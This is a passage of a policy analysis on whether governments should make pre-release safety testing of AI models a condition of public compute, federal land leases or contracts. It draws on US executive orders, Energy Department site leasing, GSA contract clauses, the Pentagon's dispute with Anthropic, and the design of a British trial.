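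In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without a testing agreement. The Trump administration was pressing it by email to submit its models, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

Meta released its model Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model without safeguards posed a "high risk" in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity. That label means a model's abilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. It also gave a small group of outside users access before the launch.

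Meta joined the White House accord on 29 September. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the accord does not require government testing, so joining it did not settle the administration's request for a testing agreement. It is unclear whether Meta ever signed that agreement.

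Two weeks later Meta published the safety assessment for its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company again could not rule out that, without safeguards, the models posed a high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, its own data centre. It does not need public GPUs, so making testing a condition of access to them would have given the government no leverage over any of these releases.

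In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI offered to work with federal testers in return for relief from state AI laws, rather than for computing time. For a company that sells the same model in every state, a single set of federal rules could be worth far more than a supercomputer allocation. An agency that lends GPUs cannot suspend state laws, and although Congress could, it was still at an impasse over federal AI legislation by September 2026, according to Duball.

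### Which developers would refuse

Developers have less to fear from a safety test if they expect their models to pass. Requiring the test in exchange for computing power could therefore attract the models that least need testing.

Suppose ten startups apply for public compute. Eight have a 2% chance of an adverse finding, and the other two, which are building tools for offensive hacking, have a 40% chance. Delay and disclosure would cost each startup $500,000, as in the earlier example. The table shows how three offers would affect their decisions.

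| Value of the compute | Cost of an adverse finding | Total cost to a low-risk startup | Total cost to a high-risk startup | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | The eight low-risk startups |
| $3 million | $5 million | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | All ten |
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.52 million | $0.9 million | All ten |

Under the first offer, the government tests eight of the ten models but should expect to find only a sixth of the problems, because the two startups that refused account for most of the risk. It can bring them in by tripling the compute it offers or, more cheaply, by softening the consequences of a bad result, for instance by letting a developer fix a weakness before anyone else hears of it. The government could therefore end up testing fewer dangerous models under a strict condition than under a mild one.

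The example assumes that startups know how risky their models are. Large developers often do, since they run their own tests before release, as Meta did. A startup applying for compute has not yet trained its model and may have only a vague idea of what the model will be able to do. If it signs before training starts, it has no test results to help it decide. But it knows its field of research, and a company planning a hacking model can guess that testers will look at it closely.

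A refusal still has some benefit. The state avoids paying for a dangerous model that nobody outside the company will examine, and the developer has to find the money elsewhere, which may delay the project. But officials should not treat a refusal as an admission that the model is dangerous. A company might also refuse because it has promised to keep a customer's data confidential, or because it has to meet a launch date.

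Selection matters more among large companies, because those with the most capable models usually gain least from a grant. British public compute will still reach some models worth testing, because Sovereign AI's priorities include health and life sciences and "dual-use systems" (technology with both civilian and military uses).

### Terms that would change the answer

Faster testing would help most developers. A five-day screening would reduce the startup's cost of delay from $400,000 to about $67,000, and its total cost to about $420,000. The startup would then accept a grant of 140,000 GPU-hours instead of requiring 250,000. Speed matters to large companies too, as technology executives' objections to 90-day reviews showed. Industry groups welcomed the order President Trump signed in June, which has shorter reviews, but CIO Dive reported that they also praised it for being voluntary. A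 company that would agree to a 30-day test each time it was asked may still object to a binding requirement.

A developer that delays a model by a month also loses fewer customers if every other frontier developer has to wait too, because few customers have a better model to switch to. This may be why Anthropic supports mandatory tests for the whole industry, and it makes developers less willing to accept individual contracts than a law that covers all of them.

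Developers would have less to lose from disclosure if testing were more confidential. The American testing centre has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for secure computing between organisations, to research evaluations that protect private information, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such methods might let a testing body run its questions on a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. They would suit automated tests better than expert probing, in which testers need to read the model's answers and change their approach as they go.

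Legal protection is harder to get right. Developers have good reason to worry that a test report will be used against them in court. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" about its products, as Duball noted. If a law kept test reports out of court, more developers would accept testing. But they would have less reason to act on a warning they could ignore without legal risk. The law could instead protect only developers that fix the problem within a set time.

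Large companies would be more interested in land and power. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune, so a site that let it open its own data centre sooner could be valuable. If a government site brought 100,000 GPUs into use six months early, and each GPU-hour saved the company $1 compared with renting, it would save about $440 million, far more than the value of any British grant.

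Even that saving would cover only one month-long delay costing $280 million, with some money left over. A company that releases several major models a year would use it up quickly, while the lease might last for decades. If each test delayed a launch by ten days, at a third of the cost, the saving would cover four models. The bargain would be much easier to accept if the test ran alongside the company's own final checks and added no delay.

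### The burden on small companies

If large developers can decline public compute and small ones cannot, the testing requirement will apply to the companies with the fewest lawyers and the least capable models. A startup might have to wait a month for permission to launch while a competitor with richer investors released a similar model immediately. Meta put off signing an agreement despite pressure from officials, but a startup halfway through a training run on the state's GPUs could not do the same.

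The startup does receive compute that its competitor has to buy. A company that takes on $750,000 in costs to get $3 million of compute is better off, even if the test is a nuisance. The complaint is fairer when the grant is small or the testers miss their deadline, because the costs can then exceed the benefit. A government could compensate for late testing by giving the developer extra GPU-hours for each week of delay.

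A government test can also be more useful to a small company than to a large one. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 runs to more than 100 pages and covers many topics, including biology, hacking and deception, and few startups could produce anything similar. A hospital or bank choosing between a well-known developer and an unknown one may be reassured that government experts have examined the unknown company's model. The startup in the earlier calculation expected no gain in trust, but if the test won it a single large customer, that could outweigh the whole cost of the test.

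That gain depends on whether customers and other governments recognise the result. When Scale AI announced its partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, it promised that "model builders of all sizes" could test a model once and share the results with a network of testing institutes in several countries. The scheme was voluntary, and Scale AI had an interest in promoting it because it sells testing. Still, one widely accepted test would suit small developers far better than a different one for each market.

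If the testing requirements became stricter as the benefit grew, some of the burden would shift to companies that lease land or get help with a grid connection. A large developer that wanted neither would still avoid those requirements.

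## What happened to the US condition when the administration changed

The testing clause in Executive Order 14141 lasted 190 days, and no agreement containing it is publicly known. A company deciding whether to accept a testing condition needs to know how long the condition will last.

### The order's six months in force

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, the same day. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal AI law, lists it as item (ggg) among the cancelled Biden orders. Trump left the six-day-old infrastructure order in force. On 23 January he signed a new order, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, which required agencies to review what they had done under the safety order and drop anything that conflicted with the new policy.

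For the next six months the Defense and Energy departments still had instructions to lease land to AI companies on Biden's terms. They were supposed to identify sites by 28 February and invite bids by the end of March. The Energy Department did neither on time. On 7 April it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which listed 16 possible sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. The department stressed that it was only gathering information, not yet inviting bids. It cited Trump's January order, not Biden's, as the policy behind the request.

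The department kept much of Biden's design. It wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the data centres to be running by the end of 2027, almost exactly the dates in Biden's lease terms. Companies would pay for everything, including transmission line upgrades. The department asked whether companies could share computing power with researchers and which components American factories could supply. Biden's order had similar terms on spare computing power and American-made chips.

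But none of the questions, which filled ten categories, was about government testing of AI models. The closest was whether any scientific fields needed "benchmarking and support from DOE scientists", which is more about how well a model does science than whether it is dangerous. The department also asked what government data would help companies train new models. It was therefore open to giving companies land and data in exchange for computing credits, but it did not ask for access to their models.

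The lease terms in the Energy Department's request were only examples, so officials could have added testing later. They never had to decide, because Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025. The date for announcing winning bids, 30 June, had already passed by then. The Energy Department did not invite bids for its sites until the autumn, so no company can have won one under the Biden terms. The Defense Department also had sites to offer, but it is unlikely to have signed a lease with the testing clause, because it would have had to choose a site, run a competition and finish negotiations in the six months the order was in force.

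The clause had therefore stopped mattering before Trump revoked it. The order let the two departments omit terms from their leases, so an administration that did not want the clause could leave it out.

### The administration's reasons

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the White House order that replaced Biden's, revokes the earlier order in one sentence that gives no reason. Officials have explained the new policy mainly by citing speed, energy and competition. The Energy Department wrote in its April request that it wanted to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the government was using federal land to add power generation, create jobs and win the AI race.

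The administration may have objected to the energy terms in Biden's order rather than to the testing. The order required companies on federal sites to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. A gas plant would have counted only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. The largest project under the new policy, at Portsmouth in Ohio, includes 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The administration wanted gas-powered data centres, so it had to remove the energy terms, and the easiest way was to cancel the whole order.

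The administration also published its AI Action Plan on the day it revoked the order, and the plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The White House therefore probably did not oppose government testing at the time. More likely, officials did not see federal land as a way to obtain it.

The Trump administration also had more to offer than Biden, whose order included no subsidy. Under section 3 of Trump's order, the Commerce Department was to arrange financial support for qualifying projects. This support could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). The administration could have made any of these conditional on testing.

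The Energy Department kept the power to impose a testing condition after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. That power comes from the laws under which the department leases its land, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and another federal property law, and both remained in force. Biden's order had only told officials how to use it. A future energy secretary could probably put a testing clause in a lease without a new executive order, although a company might argue that model testing has too little to do with managing land.

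### Who was chosen for the federal sites

The policy of offering federal land to private data centres survived. The Energy Department went ahead with four of its 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. For Oak Ridge, it planned to judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Biden's 16 criteria had included safety and security measures and sound governance. The department's announcements on Oak Ridge and Paducah do not mention testing models or giving the government access to them, though the full bidding documents or a lease could still include such a term.

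The department chose Brookfield, an investment company, to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus at Paducah, and NextEra Energy to build its power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. Officials picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department does not appear to have announced a developer for Idaho.

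The Department of Energy received proposals for Oak Ridge but turned them down for the time being. In August 2026, a spokesman, Ben Williams, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and Portsmouth (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The department's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) had described the Portsmouth data centre in April as being on "leased land", but Williams's remarks suggest that the paperwork was still unfinished four months later.

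The biggest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant that was not among the four sites. It is also the only project with a publicly named AI developer. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt campus there. It will build, own and operate the data centres and lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028.

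Biden's clause would have handled this arrangement badly, because it bound the owner or operator of a data centre but not a developer renting space there. SB Energy, not OpenAI, would have signed the memorandum with the testers. At Paducah and Savannah River, the government has also chosen companies that build infrastructure, and whoever trains models there will probably rent the space. A future clause would have to require the owner to pass the testing duty on to its tenants.

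Forster found that SB Energy's applications for environmental permits cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant, and the first data centres may be built there rather than on federal land. Even a clause binding the tenant would not apply to models in those buildings if it covered only models developed or run on federal land. It would need to cover the whole campus, or name the tenant and cover its models wherever they run.

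### How each legal form can be undone

The table compares five ways of imposing a testing condition in the United States. An executive order is the easiest of them to cancel.

| Form | Who can undo it | What they must do | How it can fail without being cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order | Agencies delay or leave out its terms |
| Agency guidance | The agency | Withdraw or rewrite it | Companies ignore it, since guidance does not bind them |
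| Regulation | The agency, Congress or a court | Usually make a new rule and justify it, pass a resolution, or rule it unlawful | The agency stops enforcing it |
| Statute | Congress, or a court if it is unconstitutional | Pass another law | Congress provides no money for testers |
| Signed lease | The two parties together, or one of them if the lease allows it | Amend or terminate it | The government waives the developer's duty |

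A president can revoke an executive order without consulting anyone or giving reasons. Biden's safety order lasted less than 15 months and his infrastructure order a little over six months. But revocation does not automatically cancel agreements that agencies have already signed. If the Energy Department had signed a lease containing the testing clause in June 2025, the company would still have been bound by it after the July revocation.

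Guidance is not much more durable, because an agency can usually withdraw it without asking the public for comments. Companies that want an agency's help tend to follow its guidance, but a developer can stop as soon as it sees no advantage in doing so.

A regulation normally takes longer to make and to repeal. The agency publishes a proposal, considers comments and explains its decision, and courts can reject a repeal that lacks a good explanation. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Congress can cancel recent regulations more quickly, by simple majorities in both chambers and with the president's signature, so a rule finished in the last months of a presidency is vulnerable if the other party wins.

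Regulations about public land may also be easier to repeal than most. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on public property, loans, grants and contracts from the usual requirement to invite public comments, although some agencies invite them anyway. Officials could use the exemption to introduce a testing rule for leases quickly, and their successors could repeal it nearly as quickly.

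A government can also leave a regulation in place and not enforce it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips to most of the world. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. A testing duty would be easy to neglect in the same way, because the public would not notice a missed evaluation.

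Repealing a statute is much harder than revoking an executive order. Both chambers must agree, a bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes to get past opposition in the Senate, and the president can veto it. The condition would last longer if a law forbade the energy secretary to lease a site without a testing agreement. If the law only allowed the secretary to require testing, the condition would be as fragile as under an executive order, because each secretary could decide again. Even the stricter law would need a testing body with enough money and staff, and Congress decides that every year.

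A signed lease protects the developer from unwanted new duties better than it protects the testing condition, which the developer would usually be glad to drop. A new administration that disliked testing could delete the clause or never send any testers.

Intel's experience is a warning that the government and a company can drop subsidy conditions when both want to, even conditions backed by a statute and a signed contract. The chipmaker's subsidy agreement with the Biden administration let the government recover money or share profits in certain circumstances. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company, and Intel announced that those provisions would no longer apply to the $2.2 billion it had already received.

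A testing clause would be harder to drop quietly if the lease required the department to publish any waiver and notify Congress. The lease could also replace general promises of cooperation with dates and amounts, so that a missed test would be an obvious breach. Local officials in Ohio have drafted payment terms for the Portsmouth project that are far more exact than the testing clause was. In November, Pike County (2026) proposed that SB Energy pay $10 million within five business days of signing and another $110 million on fixed dates up to September 2029, whether or not any building is operating. Later annual payments for each building would bring the total to $1.5 billion if all 17 were built. In exchange, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The county was still seeking public comments and had no final agreement.

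The American testing arrangements that have lasted longest so far are the least binding ones. CAISI's 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, since renegotiated, outlasted both of Biden's orders, a change of president and the institute's change of name. They lasted because both sides wanted something from them, but that reason no longer holds when a company does not want a particular model tested.

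### The return of testing in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the government was again seeking access to models before release, through CAISI's new agreements and the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. This might suggest that the revocation did little lasting harm to the aim of Biden's clause.

Much of the evidence supports that view. The clause would have applied only to companies that took federal sites. Those sites would not have been fully running until the end of 2027 on Biden's own timetable, and the first capacity at Portsmouth is now due in 2028. The clause therefore probably would not have produced any tests of models trained on federal sites by now, whereas CAISI completed dozens of evaluations without it. The voluntary agreements also cover companies such as Google and Microsoft, which could easily have avoided the clause by building their data centres elsewhere.

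But the new arrangements lack what would have been the old one's most useful feature, an obligation that companies could not abandon when testing became inconvenient. Officials could only press Meta to sign an agreement, and the framework leaves out open-weight models, which the clause would have covered at federal sites. Developers and the White House can also change their minds at any time.

A more pessimistic reading is that the politics of 2025 had made any requirement to submit to testing unacceptable to the administration, so only a voluntary system could have returned. Trump had rejected even voluntary reviews of up to 90 days.

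Later events make that claim too strong, because they showed that compulsion was possible, at least when officials thought the danger was serious. In June 2026, export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market, a far harsher step than asking for a test. By September, senior senators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models.

The exchange of public help for testing did not return. The missed opportunity is clearest at Portsmouth. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, announced the project jointly with the Energy Department in March 2026. Two months later, CAISI was signing voluntary agreements with other developers. In the same few months, and partly through the same department, the government was offering federal land for a campus that OpenAI would largely occupy and seeking access to frontier models. None of its announcements connected the land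 offer to model access.

One possible reason is that a condition may have seemed unnecessary because OpenAI had already agreed to testing. That reasoning holds as long as OpenAI keeps cooperating. But its tenancy is due to last 20 years, and if it begins in 2028, five presidential inaugurations will take place before it ends. OpenAI's leadership and its view of government testers could change just as often.

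In August 2026 the department still had leases to complete at Portsmouth and Paducah, so it could ask for a testing clause. Once it signs them without one, a later administration that wants the clause will need the companies' consent or have to offer them something else in exchange.

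## Whether such conditions would set useful precedents

A testing clause in one lease or grant would cover few models. It could do more good if other agencies copied its wording, its test methods became standard in the industry, legislators concluded from its costs that testing is affordable, or other governments adopted it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 before any known lease included its testing clause, so that clause had no chance to spread. American rules for government purchases of AI have a longer record.

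### Copying between contracts

On the day he revoked that order, Trump signed another, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which required agencies to buy only large language models whose developers had followed two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, gave agencies until March 2026 to add the principles to their purchasing policies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also advised agencies to make contract terms on the principles "material to eligibility and payment", so that they could end the contract of a vendor that refused to correct a problem.

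The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then wrote a standard clause. Under the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that a later draft was meant for GSA's government-wide contracts, so many agencies would use the same clause.

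GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and officials may add it to existing contracts. It lets the government run automated tests of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards. A right to test AI models for safety has therefore already spread through standard contract wording, and a compute agreement could adopt the seven-day rule as a trigger for retesting. But the clause covers products the government is buying, which are often on sale already, so it would not give testers early access to a new model.

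Another term spread quickly and then failed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. By March GSA's draft clause included a similar term allowing use for any "lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After industry objected, GSA retreated from the term in June, a change described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppliers accepted the government's right to test a model more readily than an unlimited right to use it, which is mildly encouraging for a testing condition.

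Contract wording can also spread down a supply chain. GSA's contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop or run a language model handling government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A federal lease could likewise pass a testing duty on to tenants. This works only if the contractor has some bargaining power. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that, under an early draft, would have had to vouch for an AI supplier whose standard online terms it could not negotiate.

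### From voluntary practice to expected practice

Test methods can become standard practice even when no contract requires them. In a June 2026 analysis of Executive Order 14409, the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". In a negligence case, a court considers whether a company took reasonable care. If most developers submit their models for testing, a developer that didn't may find its decision hard to defend. Customers, insurers and investors could start to expect testing for the same reason.

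Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how a standard written for one purpose can shape a wider market. The example is plausible, but the scheme dates only from spring 2026 and applies only to state vendors.

An older case, in which a voluntary document acquired legal weight, supports the argument better. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Less than 18 months later, in 2024, Colorado passed an AI law that, in its original form, gave companies that followed the framework a possible legal defence. Colorado later postponed the law.

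The federal testing framework may take longer to become an accepted standard because the government has kept it secret. A judge cannot easily compare a company's conduct with an unpublished standard, and a customer cannot ask for proof that a model met it. Anthropic also skipped a British test in September 2026 without obvious penalty. Published methods have spread more easily. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, has adopted Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

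Public methods can still change with the politics of the body that maintains them. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) note in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* that Trump's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. A contract that simply required "the current NIST tests" would automatically include such changes.

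### Evidence for legislators and other governments

Experience with voluntary measures can make a law easier to pass. A year after vetoing Senate Bill 1047, California's governor signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Several already did so, and legislators could therefore see that the requirement was workable. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it formalised existing practice.

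Nobody has comparable evidence of how many days compulsory government testing takes or how much it costs. A testing condition could supply those figures, but they would apply best to small developers, since delay costs a large company far more.

Britain, the United States and South Korea created their testing bodies within about a year of each other, but there is less evidence that governments copy each other's conditions on compute. The EU, for example, made open weights a condition of its largest grant of compute but did not require a government test.

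The choice of testing body could make a condition harder for other countries to copy. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers who submit models to the NSA, an intelligence agency, may alarm their own governments. The British or Korean government could more easily adopt a condition that relied on testing by a civilian institute with published methods.

America's programme to promote AI exports could also set a precedent. It will support packages of American chips, models, security measures and applications for partner countries. Lee and colleagues do not list government safety tests among the parts of these packages. If the Commerce Department added a test report to each package, foreign buyers would see the test methods and might ask other suppliers for the same kind of report.

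### Conditions that serve other purposes

A government that can require safety tests in exchange for help can also require other things. The "woke AI" order stated that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but it set conditions on how models must behave if their developers want federal contracts. An agency that ended a contract because the vendor broke those terms had to charge the vendor the cost of removing its model. Buyers may reasonably insist on accurate answers, but the order also made a political judgement by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models should not favour.

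Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the neutrality terms in GSA's drafts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly dropped these terms and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, so the same sentence of the contract authorises both safety tests and political ones.

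The government can assign political work to its testing body. The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. That may be useful, but a developer might wonder which opinions the next administration would ask CAISI to look for in American models.

Federal money also gives officials influence over other governments' rules. The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding if those regulations would make the funding less effective. A state that passed its own testing law could lose money under that policy. Officials could likewise use a federal compute programme to reward or punish testing, depending on who ran the programme.

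### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The harshest recent use of a contract condition concerned the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account.

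The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Judge Rita Lin called the government's supporting record "slim". In August she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) stresses that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

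In September, an appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a case about a designation under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges upheld the designation by two to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

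The dispute gives developers a reason to worry about what might happen if they refuse a condition, although it was not about safety testing and the military has a stronger claim to control its own tools than a compute provider has to control a startup. A compute contract could state that a developer that refuses a test loses only the compute, but it could not stop officials from using separate powers against the company, as they did with Anthropic.

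### False assurance

A weak test can do harm even when officials have good intentions. In the earlier example, 2% of models were dangerous, and a good test reduced that to less than 0.5% among the models that passed. Suppose instead that the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, with the same 10% rate of false alarms. The chance that a model that passed was dangerous would be

(0.02 × 0.7) ÷ (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6%.

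The pass would mean very little. If a dangerous model causes £1 billion of harm, the expected harm from a model that passed would be about £16 million. Suppose banks and hospitals would normally run their own checks and halve the harm, but skip them because the model has a government pass. The test would then have made things worse, because the expected harm without it would have been £10 million.

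The federal neutrality policy carries a similar risk. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB's memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The minimum documents that agencies must request all come from the vendor or the model's developer. A company could meet this requirement and advertise its model as approved for federal use even though no official had tested it.

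Developers could also cite a testing condition as proof that no general law is necessary. The argument would be weak, since the condition wouldn't cover companies that refused public compute, but it might persuade a busy legislator. The woke AI order shows that a government can easily set conditions for its own suppliers while remaining reluctant to regulate anyone else. In California, by contrast, voluntary practice helped a law to pass. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the results are public. Legislators who can read that several large developers declined the offer will find it harder to believe that the condition is enough.

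### Limits on the condition

The contract can reduce the risk of misuse by listing the subjects of the tests, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It should not include an open-ended phrase like GSA's "other factors determined by the Government", so that adding a subject would require a public amendment. It could also bar officials from using the test results in decisions about unrelated contracts.

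Publishing the criteria would help with both misuse and false assurance. GSA took two rounds of comments on its clause before removing most of the neutrality language, but outsiders cannot comment on a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to frontier models, because the government has no public standard for choosing them. Under a testing condition, each published result should state which version the testers examined, what they did not test, and how much a pass reduces the chance of danger. Independent testers would make those statements more believable, though they could not stop an administration from choosing a political purpose for the condition.

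A sunset date would force officials to justify the condition again. OMB's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. GSA's clause, which came partly from the same policy, remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. The memo could expire while its wording stayed in hundreds of contracts, so each copied clause needs its own end date.

A developer with a 20-year lease could wait out a testing condition that had a three-year sunset date. A fixed end date could still be used for a grant, while a long lease could require a public review every three years and keep the testing duty in force unless the review recommended ending it.

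### What a trial should record

The British government could run a useful trial in its next round of compute grants. Before the round opened, it would have to publish what it planned to measure and commit to reporting the results, including embarrassing ones.

| Measure | What to record | The mistake this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The planned release date, fixed before testing; the dates when access worked and testing ended; the actual release date | Blaming the test for a launch that was already late |
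| Findings | The severity of each weakness, and whether the developer already knew about it | Crediting testers with the developer's own discoveries |
| Changes before release | What the developer changed, whether it had planned to, and whether a retest confirmed the fix | Counting cosmetic changes as safety improvements |
| Refusals | Who withdrew, at what stage, in which field and for what stated reason | Mistaking a willing group for a typical one |

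Developers could give their own test results to a third party before government testing began, so that new findings could be separated from what developers had already found. Testers should also log their staff time and computing costs, since legislators would want to know what a larger scheme would cost. After a model's release, testers should record incidents and flaws they had missed.

Randomly assigning applicants to an offer with or without testing would be the better way to measure how testing affects acceptance. Comparing successive rounds of grants would be easier but unreliable, because the amount of compute on offer and the models change quickly. Sovereign AI already attracts enough applicants for two groups of 100. If 90 applicants accepted the ordinary offer and 75 accepted the one with testing, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of five would be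 too small to interpret.

The testers could run the same tests on the second group's models after release. If those models had more serious weaknesses than the first group's had at launch, testing before release probably helped. Projects with obvious dangers, such as tools for offensive hacking, should be left out of the random assignment and always be tested before release.

The number of models tested would limit what the trial could establish about safety. If testers examined 30 models and six developers made important changes, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. If testers found no severe danger in any of the 30, the true rate of severe danger could still be as high as 10%. Several rounds of testing, or a shared trial with another country, would narrow these ranges.

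A trial among startups would also reveal little about how a company like OpenAI would respond to a testing clause in a lease. The government could learn something from a single large tenant by recording the same four things for every model the tenant released, and any terms the tenant rejected during negotiations. If a large developer refused to sign, it would also be worth publishing its stated reasons and the value of the site it gave up.
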